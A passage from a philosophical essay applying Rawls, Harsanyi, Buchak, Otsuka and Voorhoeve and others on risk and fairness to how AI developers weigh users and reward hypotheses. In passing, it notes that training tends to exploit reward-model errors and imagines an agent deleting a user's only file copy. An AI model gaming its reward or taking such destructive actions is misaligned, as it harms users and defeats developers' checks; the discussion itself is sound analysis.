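Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and doesn't apply to how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi responded with the larger example of a health service, which may have to choose between hundreds of thousands of patients who would benefit greatly from treatment and hundreds of thousands who are hopelessly ill. He asked how many people must be involved before different moral principles apply.

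This defeats Rawls's reply if "macro" just means "involving many people". Even so, Rawls can say that the difference principle doesn't cover the larger cases either, because he limits it to basic institutions and to needs in the normal range. But then the principle doesn't help decide who should get scarce treatment, and it presumably wouldn't help a developer decide which users a system should serve best.

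Rawls also thought counterexamples had limited force, because every theory probably goes wrong somewhere and theories should be judged by which does best overall. Harsanyi answered that his examples challenged the most basic principle of Rawls's theory, not its details.

Both theories have trouble with saving for future generations. If technology will make later generations richer, the difference principle seems to forbid saving, because saving takes from a poorer generation to give to richer ones. Rawls avoids this by assuming that people behind the veil care about their descendants, and Harsanyi calls the assumption ad hoc. But Harsanyi admits that utilitarian calculations with plausible-looking numbers can require a country to save more than half its income. He avoids that conclusion by arguing that extra wealth would do less for future people than those numbers imply.

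### Buchak's middle position

Rawls also objected to Harsanyi's use of utilities that economists infer from choices between gambles. He thought these utilities reflected people's taste for gambling, which he considered morally irrelevant. Harsanyi replied that the utilities show how much people care about things. If someone pays $5 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000, expected utility theory implies that the $1,000 matters at least 1,000 times as much to that person as the $5.

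This inference assumes that the buyer maximises expected utility. On Buchak's theory, the buyer may instead be giving a 1 in 1,000 chance more than a thousandth of the weight. Buchak separates how much people value each outcome from how willing they are to accept worse results in some outcomes for better results in others. A risk function, r(p), describes this willingness by giving the weight of a benefit that a person has probability p of receiving.

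In her example, someone with a dull but stable job, worth 4, considers joining a start-up:

| Result of joining | Probability | Utility | Chance of doing at least this well | That chance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company fails | 20% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Moderate success | 50% | 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| Great success | 29% | 6 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Amazing success | 1% | 7 | 1% | 0.0001 |

(Buchak's text lists the utilities in reverse, so that amazing success is worth 1 and failure is worth 7. Her calculations use the order shown here.)

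The expected utility of joining is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.29 × 6 + 0.01 × 7 = 4.01, slightly more than the 4 from staying. The risk-weighted calculation starts from the guaranteed 1 and adds each improvement multiplied by its weight. With r(p) = p², the result is 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10, so a person this cautious should stay. Someone who likes risk and uses the square root of p would value joining at 4.88.

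If we read the probabilities as shares of the population, these numbers describe Buchak's unequal society, where 20% of people have barely enough to live on and 1% are very rich. Someone behind the veil with the risk function p² would therefore prefer a society where everyone has 4. The risk function r(p) becomes the importance function I(s) of a rank-weighted rule.

One more premise is necessary, because reasonable people have different risk functions and society needs a single ranking. Buchak gives everyone behind the veil the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, which she thinks we should also adopt when choosing for a stranger. For each p, society uses the lowest weight that any reasonable risk function gives.

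Buchak thinks it would be unreasonable never to drive for fear of an accident, but she accepts that nobody can say exactly where reasonable caution ends. Her argument therefore supports a family of welfare functions, and people who accept the argument could still disagree about A and C, depending on whether they think p² or p³ is the limit of reasonable caution. On her view, a survey of people's actual attitudes to risk wouldn't settle the disagreement.

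She defends the cautious attitude partly by considering how we would justify a policy to people who would have done better under another one. All of them deserve a justification, but the worse off deserve a stronger one. Better-off people can accept losing 20 units so that worse-off people gain 10, but they may not be able to accept losing 2,000. This view of fairness is plausible, but it is directly about what people can demand of one another, so someone could use it to support a rank-weighted rule without imagining a lottery.

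Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, describes a version of maximin that gives the worst outcome infinite weight but still counts improvements in other outcomes. A person who used it behind the veil of ignorance would put the worst-off first without ignoring gains to everyone else.

### When everyone prefers the other policy

Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, applies Buchak's method to policies with uncertain results. In one example, Cat and Dan face two equally likely states of the world. Both have the risk function p², so each puts 3/4 of the weight on the worse of two equally likely outcomes.

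| | Cat, state 1 | Dan, state 1 | Cat, state 2 | Dan, state 2 | Value to Cat | Value to Dan | Value behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy E | 24 | 32 | 56 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 30 |
| Policy F | 52 | 24 | 24 | 52 | 31 | 31 | 31 |

Policy E is worth (3/4) × 24 + (1/4) × 56 = 32 to Cat, and Dan gets 32 for certain. Policy F is worth 31 to each of them, so both prefer E. But someone behind the veil faces four equally likely possibilities, because they could be Cat or Dan in either state. The same risk function gives these possibilities weights of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, from worst to best, so E is worth 30 to that person and F is worth 31.

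This happens because the veil turns the table into a single list of four numbers. A person who sees only the list cannot tell that both of Dan's results under E are 32 and that he therefore takes no risk. Harsanyi's version avoids the problem because a policy with a higher expected utility for every person also has a higher average over the list.

The method can also favour a policy that leads to a worse distribution in every state. Suppose a third policy gives Cat and Dan 32 each in state 1, and gives Cat 56 and Dan 24 in state 2. Its rank-weighted score is 32 in both states, compared with 31 for F, but the person behind the veil still prefers F by 31 to 30. Nebel considers evaluating the two kinds of uncertainty in separate steps, and finds that this prevents only one of the two problems, depending on the order of the steps.

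Buchak limits her argument to policies whose results are certain, so these cases don't contradict it directly. But she wants policies that we can justify to each person, and F is hard to justify to Cat and Dan when both would rather have E. The restriction would also exclude most real decisions from her argument, since developers, like governments, rarely know exactly how a policy will affect each person. Nebel concludes that people who like rank-weighted rules should defend them without the veil. He doesn't think the examples refute the rules themselves.

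### Unknown chances

Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, drops the assumption that people behind the veil are sure of the odds. Many people would pay more for a bet on a coin they know is fair than for a bet on one they know has either two heads or two tails, even though they have no more reason to expect heads from one than from the other. This preference for known probabilities is called ambiguity aversion. Stefánsson argues that it is a kind of risk aversion, because people who have it dislike spread in what the chances might be. If people behind the veil must have the most cautious reasonable attitude, then they should be averse to ambiguity too.

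Buchak's theory can't represent this attitude, so Stefánsson uses one in which the value of an outcome can depend on how likely it was. Behind the veil, likelihoods become shares of the population, and the value of a society is

V = sum over groups i of (share of people in group i) × (value of being in group i, given the whole distribution)

In his illustration, two kinds of life have values of 9 and 4 on their own. In a society where half the people live each kind, the values fall to 3 and 2. The average is then 2.5, whereas a utilitarian would calculate 6.5. The rule becomes utilitarian if people stop caring about the chances once they know the outcome. Otherwise it allows equality to be valuable in itself, which Buchak and prioritarians deny.

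Ambiguity aversion doesn't always favour equality, although Stefánsson describes the result as a form of egalitarianism. For example, half the people in one society might have excellent lives and half lives barely worth living, while another society has an even chance of giving everyone the excellent life or everyone the poor one. By the same reasoning as with the coins, an ambiguity-averse person would prefer the first society, even though everyone in the second would be equally well off whatever the outcome.

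Harsanyi and Buchak could also reply that if equal chances stand for equal moral weight, they are part of the set-up, so people behind the veil have no uncertainty about the probabilities. Stefánsson acknowledges that readers might insist on known probabilities, or might conclude that an argument so sensitive to small modelling choices cannot settle how anything should be distributed.

### How much the choosers should know

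Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects that Buchak's choosers know too much. To calculate a risk-weighted average, they need to know which social classes would exist under each principle of justice and how many people would belong to each. With maximin, they would only need to know how the worst-off would fare. Weithman doubts, for example, that anyone could predict class sizes in a society that maximised average utility, because those sizes would depend on the wages needed to fill necessary jobs, and those wages would depend on people's tastes, their envy and the available technology.

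In a later article that Weithman discusses, Buchak argues that if information about class sizes did exist, people behind the veil should have it, since it wouldn't help anyone favour their own class. Weithman agrees that it wouldn't make them biased. But he worries that if they chose principles in the light of one society's class sizes, they would take for granted whatever produced those sizes, which could include injustices such as unequal power in the labour market. People couldn't then use those principles to criticise the injustices.

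Weithman aims this objection at principles for a society's basic institutions, and he allows that Buchak's approach may suit narrower questions, such as how to distribute scarce medical resources. Choosing a policy for a chatbot seems closer to the narrower questions, and a developer may well know how many users are in each group. But a version of the problem remains. If a group is small because its members gave up on a system that served them badly, weights based on current users will make the group count for less.

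### What people choose in experiments

In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) asked real groups to agree on a principle for distributing income before their members knew what their own incomes would be. According to a blog post, *Rawls Part III*, only 10 of 83 groups chose to maximise the average and just one chose to maximise the minimum. The clear favourite was to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum income, a compromise that none of the three theories recommends.

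Depending on the floor, this rule can pick any of the policies in the running example: A with no floor, C with a floor of 5, and B with a floor of 6. So a group that agrees on the rule still has to agree on the floor.

People may choose such rules as insurance or because they think the rules are fair. *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance* (Bjerk, 2016) found that participants' views on redistribution became more extreme as they became more certain about their own incomes. Most seemed to want redistribution as insurance against bad luck, not for the sake of equality. This is roughly how Harsanyi and Buchak imagine people behind the veil, who pursue their own interests and are impartial only because they don't know who they will be.

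*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reached a different conclusion in five studies with 2,508 participants. People who did not know their own position were more likely than those who did to choose principles for AI that prioritized the worst-off, and more likely to endorse that choice on reflection. They thought more about fairness, and neither their politics nor their attitudes to risk explained the difference.

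The participants seem to have treated the veil as a prompt to think about fairness rather than as a gamble. If people usually respond this way, the case for deriving a welfare function from attitudes to risk is weaker. Both findings may be right, since people may think more about insurance when dividing up money than when choosing principles for AI.

Experiments like these can show which rules people will accept when they can't bias them in their own favour, which matters to a developer who wants users to regard a system as legitimate. The experiments are weaker evidence about which rule is fair, because participants still know their tastes, attitudes to risk and country, all of which Rawls would hide from them. Participants also have only a modest payment at stake, while Rawls's case for maximin depends on the danger of ending up with a life that nobody could accept.

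A choice behind the veil is also not the same as consent. The person who has nothing under policy A might have accepted a nine in ten chance of getting 10, but nobody offered them the gamble.

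## The separateness of persons as an objection to the parallel

The veil of ignorance turns a conflict between ten people into a gamble for one person. Many philosophers think this step leaves out something important. Rawls himself objected that utilitarianism extends a rule that is rational for one person to a whole society, so that it "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Other philosophers have since raised a version of this objection against prioritarian rules, which add up a concave function of each person's well-being, and it also applies to CVaR.

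### Two children or one

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, compared choices that affect one person with choices that affect several. In a later chapter, *Equality versus Priority*, they assigned numbers to two cases based on Nagel's example of a family deciding where to live.

In the first case, a parent must choose whether to live in the city or a suburb with two young teenagers. Ann is healthy, and Ben will soon develop a serious physical disability. In the city, Ben would get medical help that relieves some of the effects, but Ann would be hemmed in and go to a mediocre school. In the suburb, Ann would flourish but Ben would get no treatment. In the second case, the parent has one child, Cathy, who is healthy now but has a 50% chance of developing the same disability. The parent has to choose before anyone knows whether she will, and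 the family can't move again.

| | Ann, or Cathy if healthy | Ben, or Cathy if disabled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60 | 39 | 49.5 |
| Suburb | 70 | 30 | 50 |

When there are two children, many people would choose the city. Ann loses ten points, but Ben, who is much worse off, gains nine. When there is only one child, Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the parent has strong reason to choose the suburb, because it is better for Cathy on average and nobody else's interests are at stake.

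No rule that depends only on the numbers and their weights can give both answers. The mean ranks the suburb higher in both cases, while the square-root rule and CVaR at any tail share below 95% rank the city higher in both.

The numbers are defined so that one option has a higher average for Cathy exactly when someone thinking calmly, with all the relevant information and only her interests in mind, would prefer it for her. They therefore already reflect any sensible fear of the worst outcome. If life in the suburb with the disability were bad enough to make a careful guardian choose the city, its number would be lower than 30. Giving the worst outcome extra weight would count that fear twice.

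### The argument in steps

The objection to using one rule for both cases has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When the same person faces a possible gain and a possible loss, we may weigh them by that person's interests alone.
2. When one person would gain and another would lose, we may not weigh them in that way, because the gain does not compensate the person who loses.
3. A rule that looks only at a list of numbers and their weights has to treat the two situations alike.
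4. So no such rule is right for both.

If Cathy becomes disabled in the suburb, her parent can tell her that the suburb was the better bet for her, given what anyone knew at the time. Otsuka and Voorhoeve trace this justification to the "unity of the individual", since both futures were possible futures of hers. The parent can't say the same to Ben, because the suburb had no chance of benefiting him. Ben can also object that his sister, who was already better off, received a benefit when he could have had one nearly as large. Otsuka (2012), in *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, distinguishes these two complaints, the first about the missing justification and the second about competing claims.

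Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, repeats the philosopher David Brink's warning that if only a gain to the same person could make up for a loss, the only acceptable changes would be ones that leave nobody worse off. The parent then couldn't justify choosing the city to Ann either. The second premise must therefore make the weaker claim that a gain to someone else justifies a loss less well than a chance of gain for the person who bears it.

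Some people would choose the city for Cathy too, so Otsuka and Voorhoeve give another pair of cases that doesn't depend on her. Denise and Edmund would both have 60 in the city. The suburban school is equally likely to be excellent at sport and decent at art or to be decent at sport and poor at art. In one version, Denise cares about both subjects and the move doesn't affect Edmund. In the other, Denise cares about sport and Edmund cares about art.

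| | Denise, good school | Edmund, good school | Denise, poor school | Edmund, poor school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Suburb, Denise cares about both | 70 + d | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Suburb, Edmund cares about art | 70 + d | 60 | 60 | 50 |

However much extra weight low levels of well-being get, d can be chosen so that the suburb is only just acceptable when Denise faces both the gain and the loss. Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that the suburb is then unacceptable when the loss would fall on Edmund, who has no chance of gaining. A prioritarian rule gives the same result in both cases because they contain the same numbers. If the rule uses square roots, d has to be about 0.91 in each.

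This pair is adapted from Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, whose example is about two visually impaired boys. They point out that many egalitarian rules also fail the test. In both versions, the gap between the children is 10 + d if the school is good and 10 if it is poor, so a rule based only on inequality in the final outcomes can't distinguish the versions. The children's prospects do differ between the versions. When Denise faces both risks, her average is 60 + d/2 and Edmund's is 60. When Edmund faces the loss, the averages are 65 + d/2 and 55.

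Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey offer two ways to account for this. One treats unequal chances as unfair, in addition to unequal outcomes. The other, the Competing Claims View, gives a person a stronger claim to a benefit if that person is worse off than the others whose claims compete with it, but doesn't treat inequality as bad in itself. Either way, the payoff table has to show who gets each payoff in each possible state of the world.

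*Risk and the Unfairness of Some Being Better Off* (Rowe, 2019) gives a narrower account of when claims compete. Two children are going blind. One treatment gives a child partial sight, worth 0.8, for certain. The other has an even chance of a full cure, worth 1, or blindness, worth 0.65, so it averages 0.825. If the risks are independent and a doctor can treat each child separately, Rowe would give both children the riskier treatment. One child may end up blind while the other sees, but neither gains at the other's expense. Similarly, a chatbot that adapts to each user separately can take a risk for one user without making another worse off. A fixed policy that pleases nine users by failing the tenth gives the tenth a complaint.

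### A tail objective for a single user

Now suppose the columns are two equally likely hypotheses about what one user wants. One policy scores 60 or 39, depending on which hypothesis is true, and the other scores 70 or 30. A developer who maximises CVaR with a tail share of 5% or 50% will choose the first policy, although the second is better for the user on average.

The sacrifice here is only half a point, but it can be much larger. In the table of ten columns, CVaR at a tail share of 5% selects policy B over policy A, and the user loses three points on average. The user may not want this protection against one hypothesis in ten, and no one else benefits from it.

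The unity of the individual is, if anything, clearer for the user than for Cathy. Otsuka and Voorhoeve made Cathy a teenager and her disability purely physical so that she would clearly be the same person in both futures. The two reward hypotheses describe the same user at the same moment, and at most one is true.

However, this shows that CVaR works against the user's interests only if the scores mean what Otsuka and Voorhoeve's numbers mean. Reward-model scores usually come from comparisons between pairs of answers, not from choices between gambles, so an even chance of 70 or 30 may not be better for the user than an even chance of 60 or 39. If falling from 39 to 30 would hurt the user more than rising from 60 to 70 would help, the cautious policy is better even by the standard of expected interest. In that case, the developer should correct the scores and then average them. The calculation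 could look just like a prioritarian one, but its purpose would be to measure the user's interests accurately.

### Can caution be right for Cathy too?

The simplest prioritarian reply is to choose the city for Cathy as well. Crisp (2011) replied along these lines in *In Defence of the Priority View*. According to Sanhueza Rodríguez's (2018) summary of the exchange in *The Priority View*, prioritarians already give the expected answer when several people are involved, so they need to defend their answer for one person.

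Porter defends it using the main example from the 2009 article. A healthy young adult will soon develop one of two impairments, with equal probability. One would leave her almost entirely bedridden, and the other would make it hard to walk more than two kilometres. A stranger can give her only one of two treatments, and must do so before anyone knows which impairment she will have. The first would let her sit up by herself if she has the severe impairment, and the second would cure the mild one. She is indifferent between the treatments. Otsuka and Voorhoeve say the stranger may reasonably be indifferent too, but that if half of a group will develop the severe impairment and the other half the mild one, the stranger should treat the severe one.

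Porter sees nothing counterintuitive about treating the severe condition in both cases, because it matters more to help the single patient if she is bedridden. He also notes that the 2009 article cites surveys showing that people share its authors' judgement about the group, but none showing that they share the one about the single patient. Martin O'Neill argues, as Weber (2014) describes in *Prioritarianism*, that the patient's indifference shows only what the treatments are worth to her and doesn't establish that they are equally valuable morally.

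All three philosophers reject the first premise, that we may weigh one person's possible gains and losses by that person's interests alone, which means they accept that morality can require a choice that, on the best available information, is worse for the only person affected. Their position is consistent, though such a choice is an odd way to act for someone's sake.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2011), in *Reply to Crisp*, answer that their objection doesn't depend on this premise. Even if Cathy's possible disability deserves some extra weight, they think Ben's actual disability deserves more. They make the same point with the case of Denise and Edmund.

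Porter therefore rejects the second premise too. A prioritarian who works out when a risk becomes worth taking for one person can say she has also worked out when one person's loss is worth another's gain. Porter thinks this doesn't ignore the separateness of persons, because prioritarians already refuse to let a larger gain to the better-off automatically outweigh a loss to the worse-off. But it means that Edmund, who could only lose from moving to the suburb, has no stronger complaint than Denise, who could have gained. I find that harder to accept than either answer about Cathy.

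Porter also suggests that even if prioritarianism ignores the unity of the individual, this may not be a fault in a theory of distributive justice. That seems right, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to apply a prioritarian rule to reward hypotheses. A theory about sharing benefits among people can be correct without telling us how to act when we are unsure what one person wants.

Parfit challenges a different assumption, that we can never be required to do what is worse on average for everyone affected. Suppose one of Tom and Ted is at 10 and the other at 80, but we don't know which. We can raise the worse-off one to 20 or the better-off one to 91. The first option gives each an average of 50, and the second gives each 50.5. Parfit would still help the one at 10, because we know that somebody is very badly off and it makes no moral difference that we don't know who it is.

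This is persuasive, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve reach the same conclusion in a similar case, with two children of whom exactly one will be disabled. But the argument depends on there being two people, one of whom is certain to be worse off. Parfit also favours the lower average when Tom and Ted are either both at 10 or both at 80. He adds that egalitarians should agree, because most other people are at 50 and Tom and Ted may be far below them. Otsuka and Voorhoeve ask us to consider Cathy without comparing her to anyone else, so his point about egalitarians doesn't settle her case.

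*A new counterexample to prioritarianism* (Ord, 2015) shows that a prioritarian can recommend an act that lowers total well-being, increases inequality and makes everyone's prospects worse. A small change to Parfit's last example has a similar result. Suppose that helping Tom and Ted if they are both badly off would raise Tom to 20 but Ted only to 18. Their averages are then 50 and 49. The other option would keep them equal, with an average of 50.5 each. The square-root rule still favours helping them if they are badly off, by 6.65 to 6.35. A prioritarian can defend this as protection against a terrible outcome, but not as fairness between Tom and Ted.

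According to Otsuka and Voorhoeve, Parfit proposed a compromise that gives priority both to people whose prospects are poor and to people who end up badly off, without saying how to balance the two. This makes the suburb easier to justify for Denise alone than for Denise and Edmund, but it can still favour the city for Cathy. The philosopher Andrew Williams suggested a different compromise, which gives the worse-off extra weight only when people's claims compete. That would mean averaging over hypotheses about one user and giving extra weight to users who are worse off than others. Otsuka and Voorhoeve consider this promising, although it gives up separability, which prioritarian rules normally have.

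### Heat or ice, chocolate or vanilla

Buchak gives a reason for caution that applies even when only one person is affected. In one example, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle.

| | Muscle spasm | Pulled muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Relief | Intense pain |
| Ice | Moderate pain | Mild pain |

Either heat or ice would be a reasonable choice for your own shoulder. For someone whose attitude to risk you don't know, Buchak thinks you should choose ice, unless a pulled muscle is extremely unlikely. Learning that most people would risk the heat shouldn't change your mind if a sizeable minority wouldn't risk it. If you know which risks the person would take, you should choose as they would.

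Buying ice cream for him is different. If you don't know whether he prefers chocolate or vanilla, neither flavour is the cautious choice. You can pick one arbitrarily or buy the one you like, and if you learn that most people prefer chocolate, that is a good reason to choose it.

Uncertainty about a reward function is only partly like the ice cream case, though both involve uncertainty about what someone wants. Suppose there is a 60% chance that he prefers chocolate, and that he gets 10 from his favourite flavour and nothing from the other. Chocolate then averages 6 and vanilla 4. CVaR never ranks vanilla higher either. At a tail share of 50%, for example, chocolate scores 2 and vanilla scores 0. The choice can therefore rest on which flavour he is more likely to prefer, without any adjustment for risk.

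If there is also a tub with both flavours, worth 5 to him whichever he prefers, chocolate still has the higher average, but the mixed tub has the higher CVaR at any tail share below 80%. Choosing chocolate is now a gamble against a safe option, so you also need to know how he feels about gambles. This makes the choice similar to the one between heat and ice. Data about other people's tastes can improve the estimate of how likely he is to prefer chocolate, but it can't show that he would rather risk getting nothing than have the mixed tub.

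A developer faces the same two unknowns: the probability of each reward hypothesis, and how much the user would give up to avoid a bad result. Preference data can help estimate the probabilities, but ordinary comparisons between answers may not reveal how much the user would give up.

Buchak believes her account also answers the separateness objection. On her account, people may take more risks with their own lives than the cautious default allows, but society may not give the worse-off less weight than the default requires. This helps explain why participants in a study she cites by Eric Nord gave the interests of the worst-off about five times as much weight as those of the best-off, while most of them were much less averse to risk.

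Her account explains why we treat risks to ourselves differently from inequality between other people, but it doesn't distinguish between choosing for one stranger and choosing for two. If Cathy is a stranger whose attitude to risk we don't know, and the most cautious reasonable attitude is to square the probabilities, the city scores 39 + 0.25 × 21 = 44.25 and the suburb 30 + 0.25 × 40 = 40. The city and the suburb get the same scores when the choice is for Ann and Ben. Someone who thinks that Ben has a complaint that a disabled Cathy would not have will still find the account incomplete.

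### Reasons for caution with one user

A developer who accepts the separateness objection can still have good reasons to be cautious with a single user. These reasons are unrelated to fairness, and each supports a different amount of caution.

Some mistakes are irreversible. Suppose a user will have 100 conversations with a chatbot, and the developer begins with policy A. If column 1 is the true hypothesis, the first conversation is worth nothing, but the user complains and the developer switches to B. The average over all 100 is then 5.94, compared with 6 from using B throughout, so trying A first does little harm. But if the system is an agent and its first mistake is to delete the only copy of the user's files, switching policies afterwards won't restore them.

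Irreversibility doesn't justify giving the worst column extra weight if the numbers already include the lasting damage. Cathy's move is permanent too, and the suburb still has the higher average because the numbers measure her well-being over her whole life. A reward model that scores one reply at a time may leave out most of the later harm. Extra weight on bad outcomes can then partly compensate for this, although a better estimate of the harm would be preferable.

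The model may also be wrong about the probabilities. If Cathy's chance of becoming disabled is 53% instead of 50%, the city is better for her on average. A parent who isn't sure of the odds to within a few percentage points has little reason to rely on the suburb's half-point advantage. An AI developer has another reason for doubt, because training tends to exploit a reward model's errors.

Finally, the user may not have agreed to the risk. The paired cases mostly set this aside. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey, for example, make their main character ten years old so that respect for his autonomy doesn't affect the answer. Buchak leaves open whether we may make a risky choice for an adult because the adult consents or just because we know what they would choose. For an AI system, the difference matters when a developer predicts from past behaviour that a user would accept a risk but never asks them.

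A coding agent can often easily ask a user whether to try an experimental repair that might destroy a file. If the user understands the risk and agrees, the agent has much less reason to choose the safer repair for that user's sake. But the user can't accept the risk on behalf of a colleague who also depends on the file.

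## Uncertainty and disagreement together: many people whose preferences are uncertain

Most developers serve many people and aren't sure what any of them wants. The payoff table then needs a number for every combination of a person and a reward hypothesis. A developer could pool all these numbers into one list and apply CVaR to it. But then she couldn't tell a policy that might fail everyone from one that always fails the same person.

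### What more data can remove

Suppose a developer is choosing between two styles of answer, X and Y. Under hypothesis 1, raters pick X 70% of the time, and under hypothesis 2 they pick it 30% of the time. She starts with even odds and collects 100 choices, 60 for X and 40 for Y. Each choice of X multiplies the odds in favour of hypothesis 1 by 7/3, and each choice of Y divides them by 7/3. The final odds are (7/3)²⁰, or about 23 million to one, so hypothesis 2 has a probability of about 4 in 100 million.

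Let a policy's payoff be the share of raters it pleases. Always giving X scores 70% under hypothesis 1 and 30% under hypothesis 2. At a tail share of 5%, hypothesis 2 makes up less than a millionth of the tail, so the CVaR is almost exactly 70% for always giving X and 30% for always giving Y. The developer chooses X. CVaR protects her against the possibility that most people prefer Y, but it does not protect the 40 raters who chose Y, because their choices count only as evidence about what the majority wants.

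Neither hypothesis fits a 60–40 split very well, but a better statistical model has the same problem. If the developer first treats every level of support for X as equally likely, the worst 5% of her posterior averages about 50% support after 100 choices. After 10,000 choices with the same split, it averages about 59%. More data therefore makes always giving X look safer, even though 40% of people still want Y.

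If each of the 100 raters has a column instead, always giving X scores 0 in 40 columns, so its CVaR over people at a tail share of 5% is 0. More data won't change that. A compromise answer worth 0.5 to everyone would have a CVaR of 0.5.

To give each person a column, the developer has to know who made which choice. From pooled counts, the developer can't tell whether 40 of 100 people always want Y or all 100 barely care and each pick Y 40% of the time. Asking the same people several times could distinguish the two cases.

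### Three policies made of the same four numbers

*Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities* (Gajdos and Maurin, 2004) discusses three policies from *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* (Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1997). The policies involve two people, here called Maya and Noor, and two equally likely states of the world. For a chatbot, each state could be a hypothesis about what both of them want.

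| | Maya, state 1 | Noor, state 1 | Maya, state 2 | Noor, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy Q | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy R | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

P always pleases exactly one person, but the developer doesn't know which. Q pleases both or neither. R always pleases Maya and never pleases Noor.

Pooling the four cells removes the difference between the policies, because each has two ones and two zeros. The mean, the square-root rule and CVaR at any tail share therefore all rank them equally. Some methods for training language models pool people and hypotheses this way.

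There are two ways to keep them separate. Ex ante evaluation first works out each person's prospects, by averaging over the states, and then applies a welfare function to the prospects. Ex post evaluation first applies the welfare function to the distribution in each state and then averages the results. If the welfare function is the minimum, the scores are:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante: lowest expected payoff | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
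| Ex post: expected lowest payoff | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The ex ante score puts P and Q above R because Maya and Noor have equal prospects under both P and Q. The ex post score puts Q above P and R because Q is the only one of the three that always leaves them equally well off. Gajdos and Maurin think there is a good case for ranking Q first, P second and R last, which neither score does.

### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's objection

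Harsanyi's argument from the veil of ignorance was one of two that he gave for adding up people's utilities. The other, his aggregation theorem of 1955, doesn't need a veil. It assumes that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, that society does too, and that society agrees with any preference or indifference that everyone shares. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, give the conclusion as

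W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

where W is society's utility, uᵢ is person i's utility, the weights aᵢ are positive and b is a constant.

In outline, the proof starts with two outcomes that give everyone the same utilities. Everyone is indifferent between them, so society must be too, and W therefore depends only on the list of people's utilities. If a fair coin decides between two outcomes, each person's utility for the toss is halfway between their utilities for the outcomes, and society's utility is halfway between its own two values. A biased coin gives other points in between. So when people's utilities move in a straight line, society's utility must too, which means W can't curve as a square root does.

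The theorem doesn't show that everyone counts equally, because doubling the scale of Maya's utility and halving her weight leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. The economist Amartya Sen also objected that utilities inferred from choices between lotteries need not measure well-being. For example, if Maya's and Noor's utilities are the square roots of their well-being, adding up the utilities gives a prioritarian rule for well-being. But someone who accepts Harsanyi's other assumptions, and agrees that a higher expected payoff in the table is better for a person, can't apply a square root to the payoffs.

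In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a pair of policies like P and R to argue against the assumption that society should maximise expected utility. The payoffs under both policies add up to 1 in each state, so Harsanyi's rule with equal weights is indifferent between them. Diamond thought society should choose P because it gives Noor a "fair shake". The economist Mark Machina later imagined a mother who can give a present to only one of her two children and would rather toss a coin than choose. Her preference makes sense, but expected utility theory can't represent it, because under that theory the value of a coin toss always lies between the values of its two results.

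Harsanyi replied that the "great lottery of life" had already given everyone an equal chance of being each person, so a further lottery adds nothing. But Noor has already lost that imaginary lottery, so it doesn't seem to make R any fairer to her.

Diamond's objection is most persuasive when somebody really tosses a coin. If the states are instead hypotheses about what Maya and Noor want, Noor already has her tastes, and the 50% describes only the developer's uncertainty. Suppose the developer asks them and learns that state 1 is true. P's payoffs are then the same as R's, so an ex ante rule that had ranked P above R would now rank them equal, although nothing has changed for Noor. P may still be better in one respect, because a developer who chooses it without knowing the state is being impartial between Maya and Noor, but this doesn't mean that Noor ever had a chance.

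### When everyone has better prospects under the riskier policy

The next table compares two pairs of policies, again with equally likely states.

| | Maya, state 1 | Noor, state 1 | Maya, state 2 | Noor, state 2 | Lowest expected payoff | Expected lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Safe | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Steady | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

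Risky gives Maya and Noor an expected payoff of 5 each, so both would prefer it to Safe, which always gives them 4 each. Ex post priority for the worse-off favours Safe, because under Risky one of them always gets nothing. The sum of the square roots of their payoffs also favours Safe, by 4 to 3.16 in each state, and would still do so if Safe gave each of them only 2.6.

The clash can arise even when everyone gets something. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, one policy gives two people 9 and 81, and another gives them 25 and 64. Under both policies, a fair coin decides who gets which amount. Each person's expected payoff is 45 under the first policy and 44.5 under the second, but the second has the higher sum of square roots, 13 to 12. Harsanyi's theorem shows that any rule that maximises expected social utility and isn't a weighted sum must sometimes go against a unanimous preference.

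Ex ante rules can respect unanimity, but they have a different problem. Steady and Swap have the same payoffs as a pair of policies that Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico published in 2006. Applied ex ante, the minimum ranks Swap higher, because Noor's expected payoff rises from 1 to 2. Yet the two policies have the same total in each state, and Swap leaves someone with 0, while everyone has at least 1 under Steady. The developer would choose a policy that is worse by her own standard of fairness in either state. Nebel showed with examples that a rank-weighted rule can have both problems behind the veil of ignorance.

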